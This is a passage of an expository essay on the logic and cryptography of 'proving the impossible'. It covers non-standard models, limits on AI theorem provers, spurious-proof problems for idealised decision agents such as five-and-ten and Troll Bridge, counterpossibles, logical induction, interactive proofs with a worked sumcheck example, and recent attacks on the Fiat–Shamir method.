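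Logicians explain the example with non-standard models, which are structures that satisfy all the axioms of Peano arithmetic but contain extra elements, each larger than every ordinary number. In a structure that also satisfies the new axiom, the "number" that supposedly codes a proof of 0 = 1 is one of these extra elements. It doesn't correspond to any finite list of statements, so nobody could write the proof down.

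The extended theory even proves its own inconsistency, because every proof in Peano arithmetic is also a proof in the extended theory. It is also wrong about some computer programs. One such program goes through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. The extended theory proves that this program stops, but the program runs forever.

ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is an impossible claim relative to ZFC. Yet adding that statement to Peano arithmetic as an axiom gives a consistent theory in which the statement has a formal proof. A proof assistant built on those axioms would correctly accept every step. The claim that no agent can prove the impossible therefore has to assume that the axioms are sound, not just consistent.

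### Claims for which consistency is enough

Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It has the form "every number passes this test", where a program can finish the test for any number. Logicians call such claims Π₁. If a consistent system that includes Robinson arithmetic proves a Π₁ claim, the claim is true, even if some of the system's axioms are false.

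To see why, suppose that such a system proved Goldbach's conjecture and that the conjecture were false. Then some even number N would not be the sum of two primes. Checking every pair of primes below N would show this, and the system can prove the result of any finite calculation of this kind. It would therefore prove that N is not the sum of two primes. But its proof of the conjecture implies that N is the sum of two primes, so the system would be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

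The argument doesn't work for claims of the form "some number passes this test", which logicians call Σ₁ ("sigma one"). If a Σ₁ claim is false, every number fails the test, and no single calculation can show that. The false axiom "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1" has this form. Consistent axioms can therefore lead to a wrong proof that a program stops, but never to a wrong proof that it runs forever. Consistency also doesn't generally rule out wrong proofs of the many claims that combine the two forms, such as "for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2".

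Kang and Kim explain that in computer security, the claim that no input will ever make a program misbehave is Π₁. If the claim is provable in a consistent theory, it is true of the program as the theory describes it, though the real machine may differ from that description.

### What a better guesser can change

The claim that a statement has a proof is Σ₁, because it means that at least one candidate passes the proof check. Finding such a candidate establishes the claim, but no number of failed attempts can refute it, because there may be a proof that the search has not yet reached.

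AI systems that prove theorems often use a statistical model to guess candidate proofs and a program to check them. Kang and Kim asked whether a good enough guesser could overcome the asymmetry. In their mathematical description, a proposer supplies a sequence of candidates for each problem, and a verifier checks them in order. A budget limits how many candidates the system tries. The system answers "yes" at the first candidate that passes and "no" if the budget runs out. The proposer can be any program that always returns a candidate, whether it lists every string in order or is a model trained on every proof ever written.

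Kang and Kim's Proposer Independence result concerns a system that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a statement has a proof. Every "yes" is correct, because a verifier has checked a proof. But if the system searches for proofs in a consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, it answers "no" for infinitely many statements that have proofs. If there were only finitely many such statements, a programmer could put them in a table and write a new program that answers "yes" for everything in the table and otherwise copies the system's answers. The new program would decide correctly, for every statement, whether it has a proof, which no program can do for such a theory.

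Alonzo Church and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a statement has a proof in a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. The reason is easiest to see when the theory is also sound, because "P stops on input x" then has a proof exactly when P stops on x. Such a program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Kang and Kim also considered a system without a budget. If its proposer eventually tries every possible candidate, the system finds every proof that exists, but it runs forever on a statement that has no proof.

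A better proposer therefore changes which candidates come first, but not which questions the system can settle. Better guessing still lets a system prove more within the same budget, and the infinitely many theorems it misses might include none that a mathematician cares about. Kang and Kim acknowledge that their note draws on known results. The note's practical lesson is that a statement may have a proof even if an excellent system fails to find one.

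A better method for an impossible claim is to look for a proof of its negation. The short proof that 2 + 2 is not 5 shows, given that arithmetic is consistent, that no search will find a proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines three properties and uses similar arguments to derive a limit on AI systems that may either answer a question or abstain.

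- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan proved that no system can have all three. One version of their proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs stop on every input. From the text of A, they constructed a program, here called G, whose input is a program P and a record T of a supposed run of A.

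1. G checks whether T is a genuine record of A reaching the verdict that P stops on every input. If it is not, G stops.
2. If it is, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because G runs only programs that A has correctly certified. But an accurate A cannot certify G. If it did, there would be a record T of that verdict, and G would stop on the pair (G, T). By step 2, G's output on (G, T) would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible. So A must abstain. People who trust A can still prove in a few lines that G always stops, using A's accuracy as a premise.

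Retraining A to recognise G does not remove the limitation, because the retrained system has a new G. A similar limitation applies to tasks with a time limit. For any number of steps, Panigrahy and Sharan constructed a program that provably does not stop within that many steps, but an accurate A cannot certify this without running for nearly as long.

The proof resembles an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who claimed that human minds surpass every machine because people can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that this argument fails. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and people cannot always tell whether a system is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan avoided this problem by including the assumption of accuracy in their definition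 of trust, and they did not claim that humans surpass every machine.

The people in the theorem succeed because they have an extra premise, not because they reason better. The theorem does not prevent A from proving that if A is accurate, then G always stops. But A cannot assume its own accuracy and certify G on that basis. If it did, G would call itself forever on the pair (G, T), and the verdict would be false. A would then be like a system that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Löb's theorem extends the point to other claims that a system might try to prove by trusting its own proofs.

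If A is inaccurate, people who trust it can still validly derive that G always stops, but one of their premises is false and G may run forever. So the theorem gives people no way to prove an impossible claim from true premises.

### Agents that could check infinitely many cases

Real computers and provers can carry out only finitely many steps. In *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, Hamkins and Lewis (2000) studied idealised machines that can carry out infinitely many. Jeffrey Kidder had first defined these machines in 1989. Such a machine runs through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on like an ordinary computer, and after all the finite steps it reaches a limit stage. At that stage, each memory cell that has settled on 0 or 1 keeps its value, and each cell that has kept changing is set to 1. The machine then continues, and can pass through further limit stages.

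An infinite machine can solve the ordinary halting problem by running the program. It outputs "yes" if the program stops and "no" if the program has not stopped by the limit stage. It could settle Goldbach's conjecture in the same way, by testing every even number. Hamkins and Lewis showed that such machines can decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic by trying all the values for each "every" and "some" in turn. The paper *Supertask Computation* adds that each arithmetical question needs only a bounded finite number of limit stages.

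Hamkins and Lewis were interested in what is mathematically possible, but they mention that physicists have described universes, consistent with general relativity, in which one observer could apparently receive in a finite time the result of another's infinite search.

The argument with the program D does not depend on runs being finite, so no infinite machine can decide halting for all infinite machines.

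An agent that could complete infinite proofs would be no better at proving impossible claims. Suppose we give an agent a rule that lets it conclude "every number has property F" once it has proved F for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its proofs may now be infinite, but the rule preserves truth, because if every case is true then so is the general statement. A false conclusion would therefore need a false premise, which would need a false premise of its own, and tracing these back must eventually lead to a false axiom. With this rule, Peano arithmetic proves every truth in its language and still no falsehoods.

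The rule would also let an infinite agent refute the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The agent could combine the separate checks of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom added is consistent under the ordinary rules, but this conclusion would contradict the axiom. No finite proof in Peano arithmetic could give the agent this reason to reject it.

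## Valid proofs that mislead an agent reasoning about itself

In agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, a "spurious proof" is a valid proof of an "if" statement that is true only because its "if" part is false. Elsewhere, the term means something that only passes for a proof. "Misleading proof" is a clearer name, because every step in these proofs is correct.

Such proofs exist because of how "if" works in classical logic. The statement "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So "if 2 + 2 = 5, then there is a largest prime" is true, and so is "if 2 + 2 = 5, then there is no largest prime". This convention rarely causes trouble in mathematics, but it can for a program that chooses between actions by proving what follows from each. The program will take only one action, so every "if" statement about taking any of the others is true.

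### Löb's theorem

If a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, we expect it to be true. One might therefore expect Peano arithmetic to prove "if P has a proof, then P" for every statement P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for the statements it proves anyway. With □P for "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic", Löb's theorem reads:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano arithmetic proves P.

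Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, and add "not P" as an axiom. The extended system then proves that P has no proof in Peano arithmetic. But P has such a proof exactly when adding "not P" leads to a contradiction, so the extended system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic proves P.

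Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H that means "H has a proof". Gödel's sentence G, which means that G has no proof, is true and unprovable if arithmetic is consistent. H could apparently be either true and provable or false and unprovable. But "if H has a proof, then H" is trivial to prove, so Löb's theorem guarantees that H has a proof, which makes H true. An agent's beliefs about its own choices can have the same structure.

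### The five-and-ten problem

A program can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its only aim is to get as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules, which let it keep whichever note it takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties agents face when they are part of the world they reason about. It uses this case to show how a logical reasoner can end up with the five.

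The details depend on how the agent searches for proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent that goes through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order. (UDT is updateless decision theory, designed for situations where the outcome may depend on a prediction of the agent's choice.) For each payoff, the agent checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It records the first provable payoff for each action, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent has an oracle that always answers these questions correctly, so time limits don't matter.

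Suppose the agent tests $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then both halves of S have proofs. The agent tests exactly these payoffs first, so it records $5 for the five and $0 for the ten, and takes the five.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
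3. So if S has a proof, S is true. Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning from the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
5. By step 1, the agent takes the five.

If the agent tested $10 as the first possible payoff for taking the ten, it would find a proof immediately, record $10 and take the ten. The argument also requires the agent's code to show the order in which it tests payoffs, because step 1 moves from "there is a proof" to "the agent records this payoff". Demski and Garrabrant's agent is simpler. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five.

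The argument is not circular, because it never assumes S. Step 1 assumes only that S has a proof, and Löb's theorem turns the result into an actual proof of S. Every step is valid, and S is true.

The agent also has not proved an impossible claim. Peano arithmetic proves both "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10", which follows directly from the rules. These statements do not contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent does not take the ten, which is true. The claim "the agent takes the ten" is impossible, since its negation is a theorem, but the argument does not prove that claim.

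The fault is in the decision rule. The agent needs to know what it would get if it took the ten, but the second half of S rules out only the case where it takes the ten and gets something other than $0.

Whoever supplies the proofs has considerable influence over the agent, even if it checks them perfectly, because the supplier can choose which true theorem the agent acts on. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent checks a proof from another program and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The supplier searches for a proof of X, the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". If X has a proof, the supplier finds it, and the agent checks it and takes action 1, which makes X true. So by Löb's theorem X has a proof, and the agent gets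 5 instead of 10.

### Repairs and their costs

The best-known repair is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov devised and Slepnev (2011) described in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action.

If the axioms are sound, the rule prevents the system from proving the misleading statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0". Suppose the system did prove it. The system also proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10", so it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take the ten, and the system would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen with sound axioms, so the agent compares the right payoffs.

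The rule works by preventing the agent from predicting itself. Benson-Tilsen described this as deliberately sabotaging the agent's self-knowledge and noted that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. Slepnev's version also needs an oracle, which no real computer has.

Another approach is to control the order of the search. An agent that considers short proofs first will take the ten in the simple problem, because the proof that the ten pays $10 is very short. But suppose the rules require a long calculation before the ten pays out. A proof that the ten pays $10 then has to follow that calculation, whereas a misleading proof only needs to show that the agent takes the five, so it may be shorter.

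Benson-Tilsen proved that his agents are guaranteed to choose the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if they test the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the system proved that such an agent would not take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, so a safe search order also limits the agent's self-knowledge.

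Demski and Garrabrant also considered an agent that occasionally acts at random, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. The agent must be unable to predict when it will do this. Even then, a rare random action may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft but would not hire an agent that steals by design.

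### Troll Bridge

An agent can avoid the five-and-ten problem by using the highest payoff it can prove for each action, instead of the first one it finds. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem that this agent still fails, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent can cross a bridge or stay. It gets 0 if it stays. If it crosses, it gets 10, unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

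The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays at least as much as staying. It can prove that crossing pays −10:

1. Suppose "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since it crosses, it must also have proved that crossing pays 0 or 10. Peano arithmetic can reproduce the agent's calculation and prove that it crosses, so it proves two different payoffs and is inconsistent.
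3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem it has a proof, and the agent stays.

Again, the proved statement is true, because the agent never crosses. Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, not to its decision not to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it has reason to avoid a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. One reader defended the agent, arguing that if it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was safe and hence that its logic was consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do.

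That defence is harder to maintain for an agent that weighs risks. In a probabilistic version, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff, but a chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. An agent that thought this unlikely should accept the risk. But if it were certain that crossing had a payoff of −10, it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge, making the agent's belief correct. Löb's theorem again turns this reasoning into a proof that crossing has that payoff, so the agent stays. It would stay even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

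Agents need the chicken rule, or something like it, to block the misleading proofs in simple problems, but in Troll Bridge the rule itself leads to another misleading proof. Demski thought that a full account of what would follow from actions the agent does not take might solve this problem, though he also allowed that Troll Bridge might be too hard.

### Conditionals with impossible "if" parts

The agent in the five-and-ten problem should ask what *would* happen if it took the ten. Philosophers call a statement about what would happen a counterfactual, and one with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. A program's output is a mathematical fact about its code, so if the program takes the five, "it takes the ten" is impossible in the same way as 2 + 2 = 5. The agent therefore needs to evaluate a counterpossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic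 Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argued for this reason that decision theory needs an account of counterpossibles, and tried to build one from causal diagrams and another from proof search.

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis proposed that "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and Lewis counted the counterfactual as true whatever C is. He pointed to how mathematicians reason when proving that there is no largest prime. They may say that if there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 would be prime, and also that it would not be. Both statements are useful steps towards a contradiction.

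Daniel Nolan argued in 1997 that some counterpossibles, conditionals that start from an impossible supposition, are false. Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass. This is impossible. Yet it seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Nolan explained the difference by comparing impossible situations as well as possible ones and asking which are most like ours.

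Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, took examples from the theory of computation. No program can solve the validity problem, which is to decide whether a statement is true in virtue of logic alone. Jenny held that if a program could solve it, a program could also solve the halting problem. This is true because halting questions can be translated mechanically into validity questions. He rejected the claim that a program could then also decide every truth of arithmetic, which is a harder problem. On Lewis's theory, both statements are trivially true because no program could solve the validity problem.

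Timothy Williamson has defended Lewis's verdict. Suppose a pupil answered 13 to 5 + 7. If 5 + 7 were 13, more would change than whether this answer was right, though it may not seem so. 5 + 6 would be 12, and continuing in this way, 0 would be 1, so a pupil with no right answers would have one. Williamson also offered an explanation of why some counterpossibles seem false. People who accept "if A were so, C would not be so" reject "if A were so, C would be so". This is a good habit when A is possible, but they carry it over to cases where A is impossible. He could also accept Jenny's mathematics, since the theorem that one problem reduces to another can be stated without "would".

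Nolan's view fits ordinary judgement better. But if impossible situations can break any law of logic, hardly any general rule for reasoning with counterfactuals survives, and somebody still has to say which impossible situations are most like ours. Lewis's view doesn't help the agent, because it makes both "I would get $10" and "I would get $0" true. Nolan's view allows that only the first is true, but the agent has no method for finding this out. Kocurek makes a similar point about functional decision theory in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Proponents of this recent theory admit they lack a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

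The agent could also avoid counterpossibles by asking what any program that took the ten would get. Benson-Tilsen noted that this gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but he wanted to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves in their surroundings. Such agents have to reason about what follows from their own output.

Neither side of this dispute thinks that anyone can prove the impossible "if" part. They disagree only about what would follow from it.

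### Probabilities for claims nobody has refuted yet

A reasoner with limited time cannot know all the consequences of its axioms. For example, it may not know whether some extremely distant digit of π is 7. If the digit is 3, the claim that it is 7 is impossible, because a long enough calculation would refute it. Before anyone has done that calculation, one chance in ten seems a sensible estimate, but ordinary probability theory requires a probability of zero for anything that logic rules out.

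Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm works like a betting market on mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the algorithm treats the share's price as the statement's probability. Each day, a separate program adds newly proved theorems to a list. The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, each a program with its own betting strategy, and calculates prices at which the traders as a group can make almost no profit.

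The guarantee is that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues measured profits and losses under every assignment of true and false to sentences that the theorems listed so far do not rule out.

A trader can profit from any lasting pattern of bad prices. For example, suppose an efficient program writes down an endless series of impossible claims, and the market keeps pricing new ones at 20 cents or more. A trader could keep selling them, wait for their refutations and make at least 20 cents each time. Since no trader can do this forever, the prices of new claims in the series must approach zero, even if refuting them takes far longer than writing them down. The price of each impossible claim also approaches zero as the algorithm runs, and the price of each theorem approaches one dollar.

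The guarantee has no deadline, so the algorithm may give an impossible claim a high probability for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues presented it as a theoretical model, since it is far too slow for practical use. Because a high probability is not a proof, the algorithm can be badly wrong about an impossible claim without having proved it.

Logical induction also supports a kind of trust in its axioms that, by Gödel's theorem, proofs cannot provide. The algorithm learns from the record of proofs so far and becomes nearly certain that its axioms yield no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even when that length grows very quickly from day to day.

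These probabilities do not solve the agent's problem, though. The probability of getting $10 if the agent takes the ten is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that it takes the ten. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Random exploration keeps the divisor above zero, but Demski reported that an exploring agent based on logical induction still fails on repeated Troll Bridge problems. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the proof based on Löb's theorem and stops crossing.

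## How a weak checker can hold an unlimited prover to the truth

The soundness theorem rules out a proof of a falsehood from true axioms, but it protects only a reader who checks every line. A capable prover might offer a proof too long for anyone to read, or report the result of a calculation that nobody else could repeat. Computer scientists have worked out how much a checker with little time can safely learn from such a prover. In their theorems, "however capable" means that the prover may use any rule to choose its next message, including rules that no computer could carry out.

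### From certificates to conversations

Some claims have evidence that is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. To show that 8,051 is not prime, a prover can supply the factors 83 and 97, and the checker only has to multiply them. To show that a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, the prover can list the towns in order. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate, and a formal proof is one too. A prover has no chance of getting a false claim accepted with a certificate. For example, 8,053 is prime, so no prover can supply two smaller whole numbers that multiply to it.

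The opposite claims are harder to prove. If a prover says that a large map has no such round trip, a list of failed attempts establishes very little, and nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that every route fails.

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed a kind of proof that takes the form of a conversation. The checker, or verifier, asks questions and accepts a very small risk of being wrong. Lecture notes from MIT describe two changes to the classical idea of proof: the verifier interacts with the prover and may make random choices.

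The verifier must finish in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the length of the claim, such as n² or n³ steps for a claim of n symbols. The prover has no such limit. An interactive proof must meet two conditions.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept it with a probability close to 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with a probability of at most ε, where ε is a small number.

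This guarantee is weaker than a proof assistant's soundness, since a proof assistant should never accept a false proof. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested an error probability of 1/2ⁿ for a statement n bits long, which is less than one in a million for a 20-bit statement.

A simple example shows why random choices help. A colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell whether the balls were swapped. If the colours are the same, nothing the friend sees depends on the coin, so even a friend of unlimited intelligence would guess right only half the time, and would have about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

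### The sumcheck protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sumcheck protocol around 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all assignments of 0 or 1 to its variables.

The example here uses arithmetic modulo 101, in which the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again, so 108 counts as 7. Because 101 is prime, the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing still hold, and mathematicians call the system a field with 101 elements. The polynomial is

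g(x, y, z) = x²y + y²z + z²x.

The polynomial has three variables and degree at most 2 in each. Its value is 1 when two of the variables are 1 and the other is 0, 3 when all three are 1, and 0 in the other four cases. The sum over all eight settings is therefore 6. An honest prover can prove this sum as follows.

1. The prover adds up g over the four settings of y and z, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, p₁(x) = 2x² + 2x + 1. The verifier checks that its degree is at most 2 and that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = 1 + 5 = 6. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and works out that p₁(10) is 221, which counts as 19. The prover must now show that the sum over y and z is 19 when x is 10.
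2. The prover sets x to 10, adds up over z only, and sends p₂(y) = y² + 99y + 10. The verifier checks that p₂(0) + p₂(1) = 10 + 9 = 19. It picks another random number, say 7, and finds that p₂(7) is 45.
3. The prover sets y to 7 as well and sends p₃(z) = 10z² + 49z + 94. The verifier checks that p₃(0) + p₃(1) = 94 + 52 = 146, which counts as 45. It picks a last random number, say 3, and finds that p₃(3) is 28.
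4. The verifier calculates g(10, 7, 3) without help. The answer is 937, which also counts as 28, so the verifier accepts.

With three variables, the verifier could have added up the eight values. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one calculation of g.

### The chance that a false total survives

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 7. It cannot send the true polynomial p₁ in the first round, because p₁(0) + p₁(1) is 6 and the verifier would reject it. It might send q₁(x) = 3x² + 33x + 36 instead. This passes the check, since q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 36 + 72 = 108, which equals 7 modulo 101.

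The difference between q₁ and p₁ is a polynomial of degree 2, so the two can agree at no more than two points, which here are x = 2 and x = 68. If the verifier happens to pick one of these, the prover is safe, because its next claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise it has another false claim to defend. If the verifier picks 10, for example, the prover has to show that the remaining sum is 60, when it is really 19.

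The same thing happens in each round. A prover with a false claim has at most 2 chances in 101 of turning it into a true one. If it never succeeds, the verifier discovers the lie in step 4 by calculating g itself. Adding up the chances for the three rounds gives

2/101 + 2/101 + 2/101 = 6/101, or about 5.9 per cent.

In general, the chance is at most the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. In the lecture slides *ZK Proofs*, Katz gives a slightly more general version in which the variables may have different degrees. If the verifier runs the whole protocol twice with fresh random numbers and accepts only if both runs succeed, the bound falls to (6/101)², or about 0.35 per cent.

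The best possible cheater comes close to this bound. It can always choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at two points, so its chance of success in a single run is 1 − (99/101)³, or 5.8 per cent. Greater intelligence cannot improve that chance, because it depends only on how many points two different polynomials can agree at and on the prover having to send its polynomial before it learns the random number.

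A small field gives no protection when there are many variables. With 100 variables of degree 2 and a field of 101 elements, the bound is 200/101, which is more than 1. With a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound is less than one in 10³⁶.

### What an unlimited prover can establish

Many questions can be rewritten as sums. Let 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". Then "A and B" becomes the product ab, and "not A" becomes 1 − a. A logical formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 at each setting of the variables that satisfies the formula and 0 at the rest. Adding up these values counts the settings that satisfy the formula. In a large enough field, a sum of 0 means that none do. The claim that a map has no round trip can be written this way, so a prover can establish it by sumcheck even though nobody knows a short certificate for it.

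In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. (As with the verifier's time, "moderate" means growing like n² or n³, not like 2ⁿ.) One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. On a large board, no existing computer could work through all the possible continuations.

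Suppose a stranger claims to have found a forced win. By Shamir's theorem, if the claim is true, someone with far less computing power could become almost certain of it by questioning the stranger. If there is no forced win, the stranger will almost certainly fail to convince the questioner, however capable the stranger is. The questioner needs to know nothing about the stranger's honesty or methods.

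The theorem also limits what the stranger can prove. For any fixed verifier, a computer with a moderate amount of memory can calculate how well the best possible prover would do, so interactive proofs of this kind work only for problems in PSPACE. The halting problem is not in PSPACE. The idealised infinite machines that Hamkins and Lewis studied could determine whether any ordinary program stops, but they could not use such a proof to convince a limited verifier of the right answer in every case.

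### Arguments, which depend on the prover's limits

Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau proposed a weaker guarantee in the 1980s. In their systems, a prover with limited computing power has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted, but an unlimited prover may succeed. Cryptographers call such a system an argument, to distinguish it from a proof.

Joe Kilian described an influential example in 1992. It starts by rewriting a long proof in a form where any attempt to prove a false claim contains errors in many places, so a verifier can find one by reading a few random spots. To stop the prover from changing the text after learning which spots the verifier wants to read, Kilian used a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, random-looking output. The prover first sends a hash of the whole proof, then reveals the spots the verifier asks for, along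 with evidence that they match the hash.

This protection depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs. For a 256-bit hash, the best general method of finding one takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is beyond any existing computer. A prover that could find such a pair could send the shared hash and later reveal whichever input suited the question.

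In an argument system, spurious proofs of false claims exist, and the verifier is safe only because they are hard to find. Faster computers or a mathematical discovery about the hash function could make them findable. A sufficiently capable agent could then get a correctly working verifier to accept an impossible claim, though the agent still would not have a formal proof of it. People use arguments anyway because they can be extremely short. Silvio Micali showed how to compress the evidence for a long computation into a single short message, with no back-and-forth between prover and verifier.

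### False statements under the Fiat–Shamir method

The record of an interactive proof convinces only the person who took part. Anyone else who reads it can't tell whether the prover knew the random numbers in advance. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing each random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can then produce the whole record alone, and anyone can check it later.

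A prover working alone can also make many attempts in private and publish only the one that succeeds. In the sumcheck example, a cheater with a 5.8 per cent chance per run would need about 17 attempts on average. Real systems therefore need an error probability so small that even an enormous number of attempts would probably all fail.

David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat–Shamir method is secure if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, but real hash functions are fixed programs that anyone can run. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that researchers in the early 2000s built protocols that became insecure with any real hash function. They had designed those protocols to fail, so most programmers assumed that practical systems were safe.

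In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that one family of practical proof systems could be made to accept false claims. These systems use the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, to prove that a program produced a certain output. Businesses that run blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, use related systems to check computations done by outside computers.

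The attack works because the program whose output is being checked can itself calculate the hash function. A malicious program can therefore work out which steps the verifier will inspect and make them look right. This is possible with any hash function. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a program that grades homework. Someone can add malicious code to it without changing any grades, then produce evidence, which the verifier accepts, that a set of wrong answers was graded "correct". The attacker needs no special computing power. But anyone who ran the program on those answers would see that the claim was false.

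The original GKR conversation remains secure against every prover, because a live verifier picks its random numbers too late for the program to predict them. Pointcheval and Stern's theorem is also still correct, but real hash functions do not satisfy its assumption, which is why the attack works.

The company Polyhedra, which offered one of the affected systems, quickly released a patch based on a suggestion by Khovratovich and his colleagues. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, proposed a different repair. Before it can calculate each challenge, the prover must solve a puzzle that takes longer than the program under examination could spend on it. The verifier can check the solution quickly, so its work barely increases. Arnon and Yogev proved this method secure in an idealised model in which the known attacks on the ordinary method succeed.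 They warned that an attacker might still exploit weaknesses of a real hash function that the model leaves out, and their analysis covers only three-message protocols.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack on Fiat–Shamir is. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that in the near term he worried more about programming errors in Fiat–Shamir systems, since developers were unlikely to choose a program with a malicious part when more efficient ones were available. Ran Canetti thought that an attacker could hide such a part in complicated code, and Yogev believed that people could use the attack to steal money. Schneier (2025) called the affected situations "still highly contrived" in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, but concluded that nobody can now prove in general that the method is secure.

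*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to a common design in recent software, in which a system runs a program to generate a statement and then proves that statement. The attacker still has to control the program. Fenzi also proved that the underlying protocol can be made secure again with a simple change, which is to make the first challenge depend on the generated statement instead of the program that generates it.

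### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

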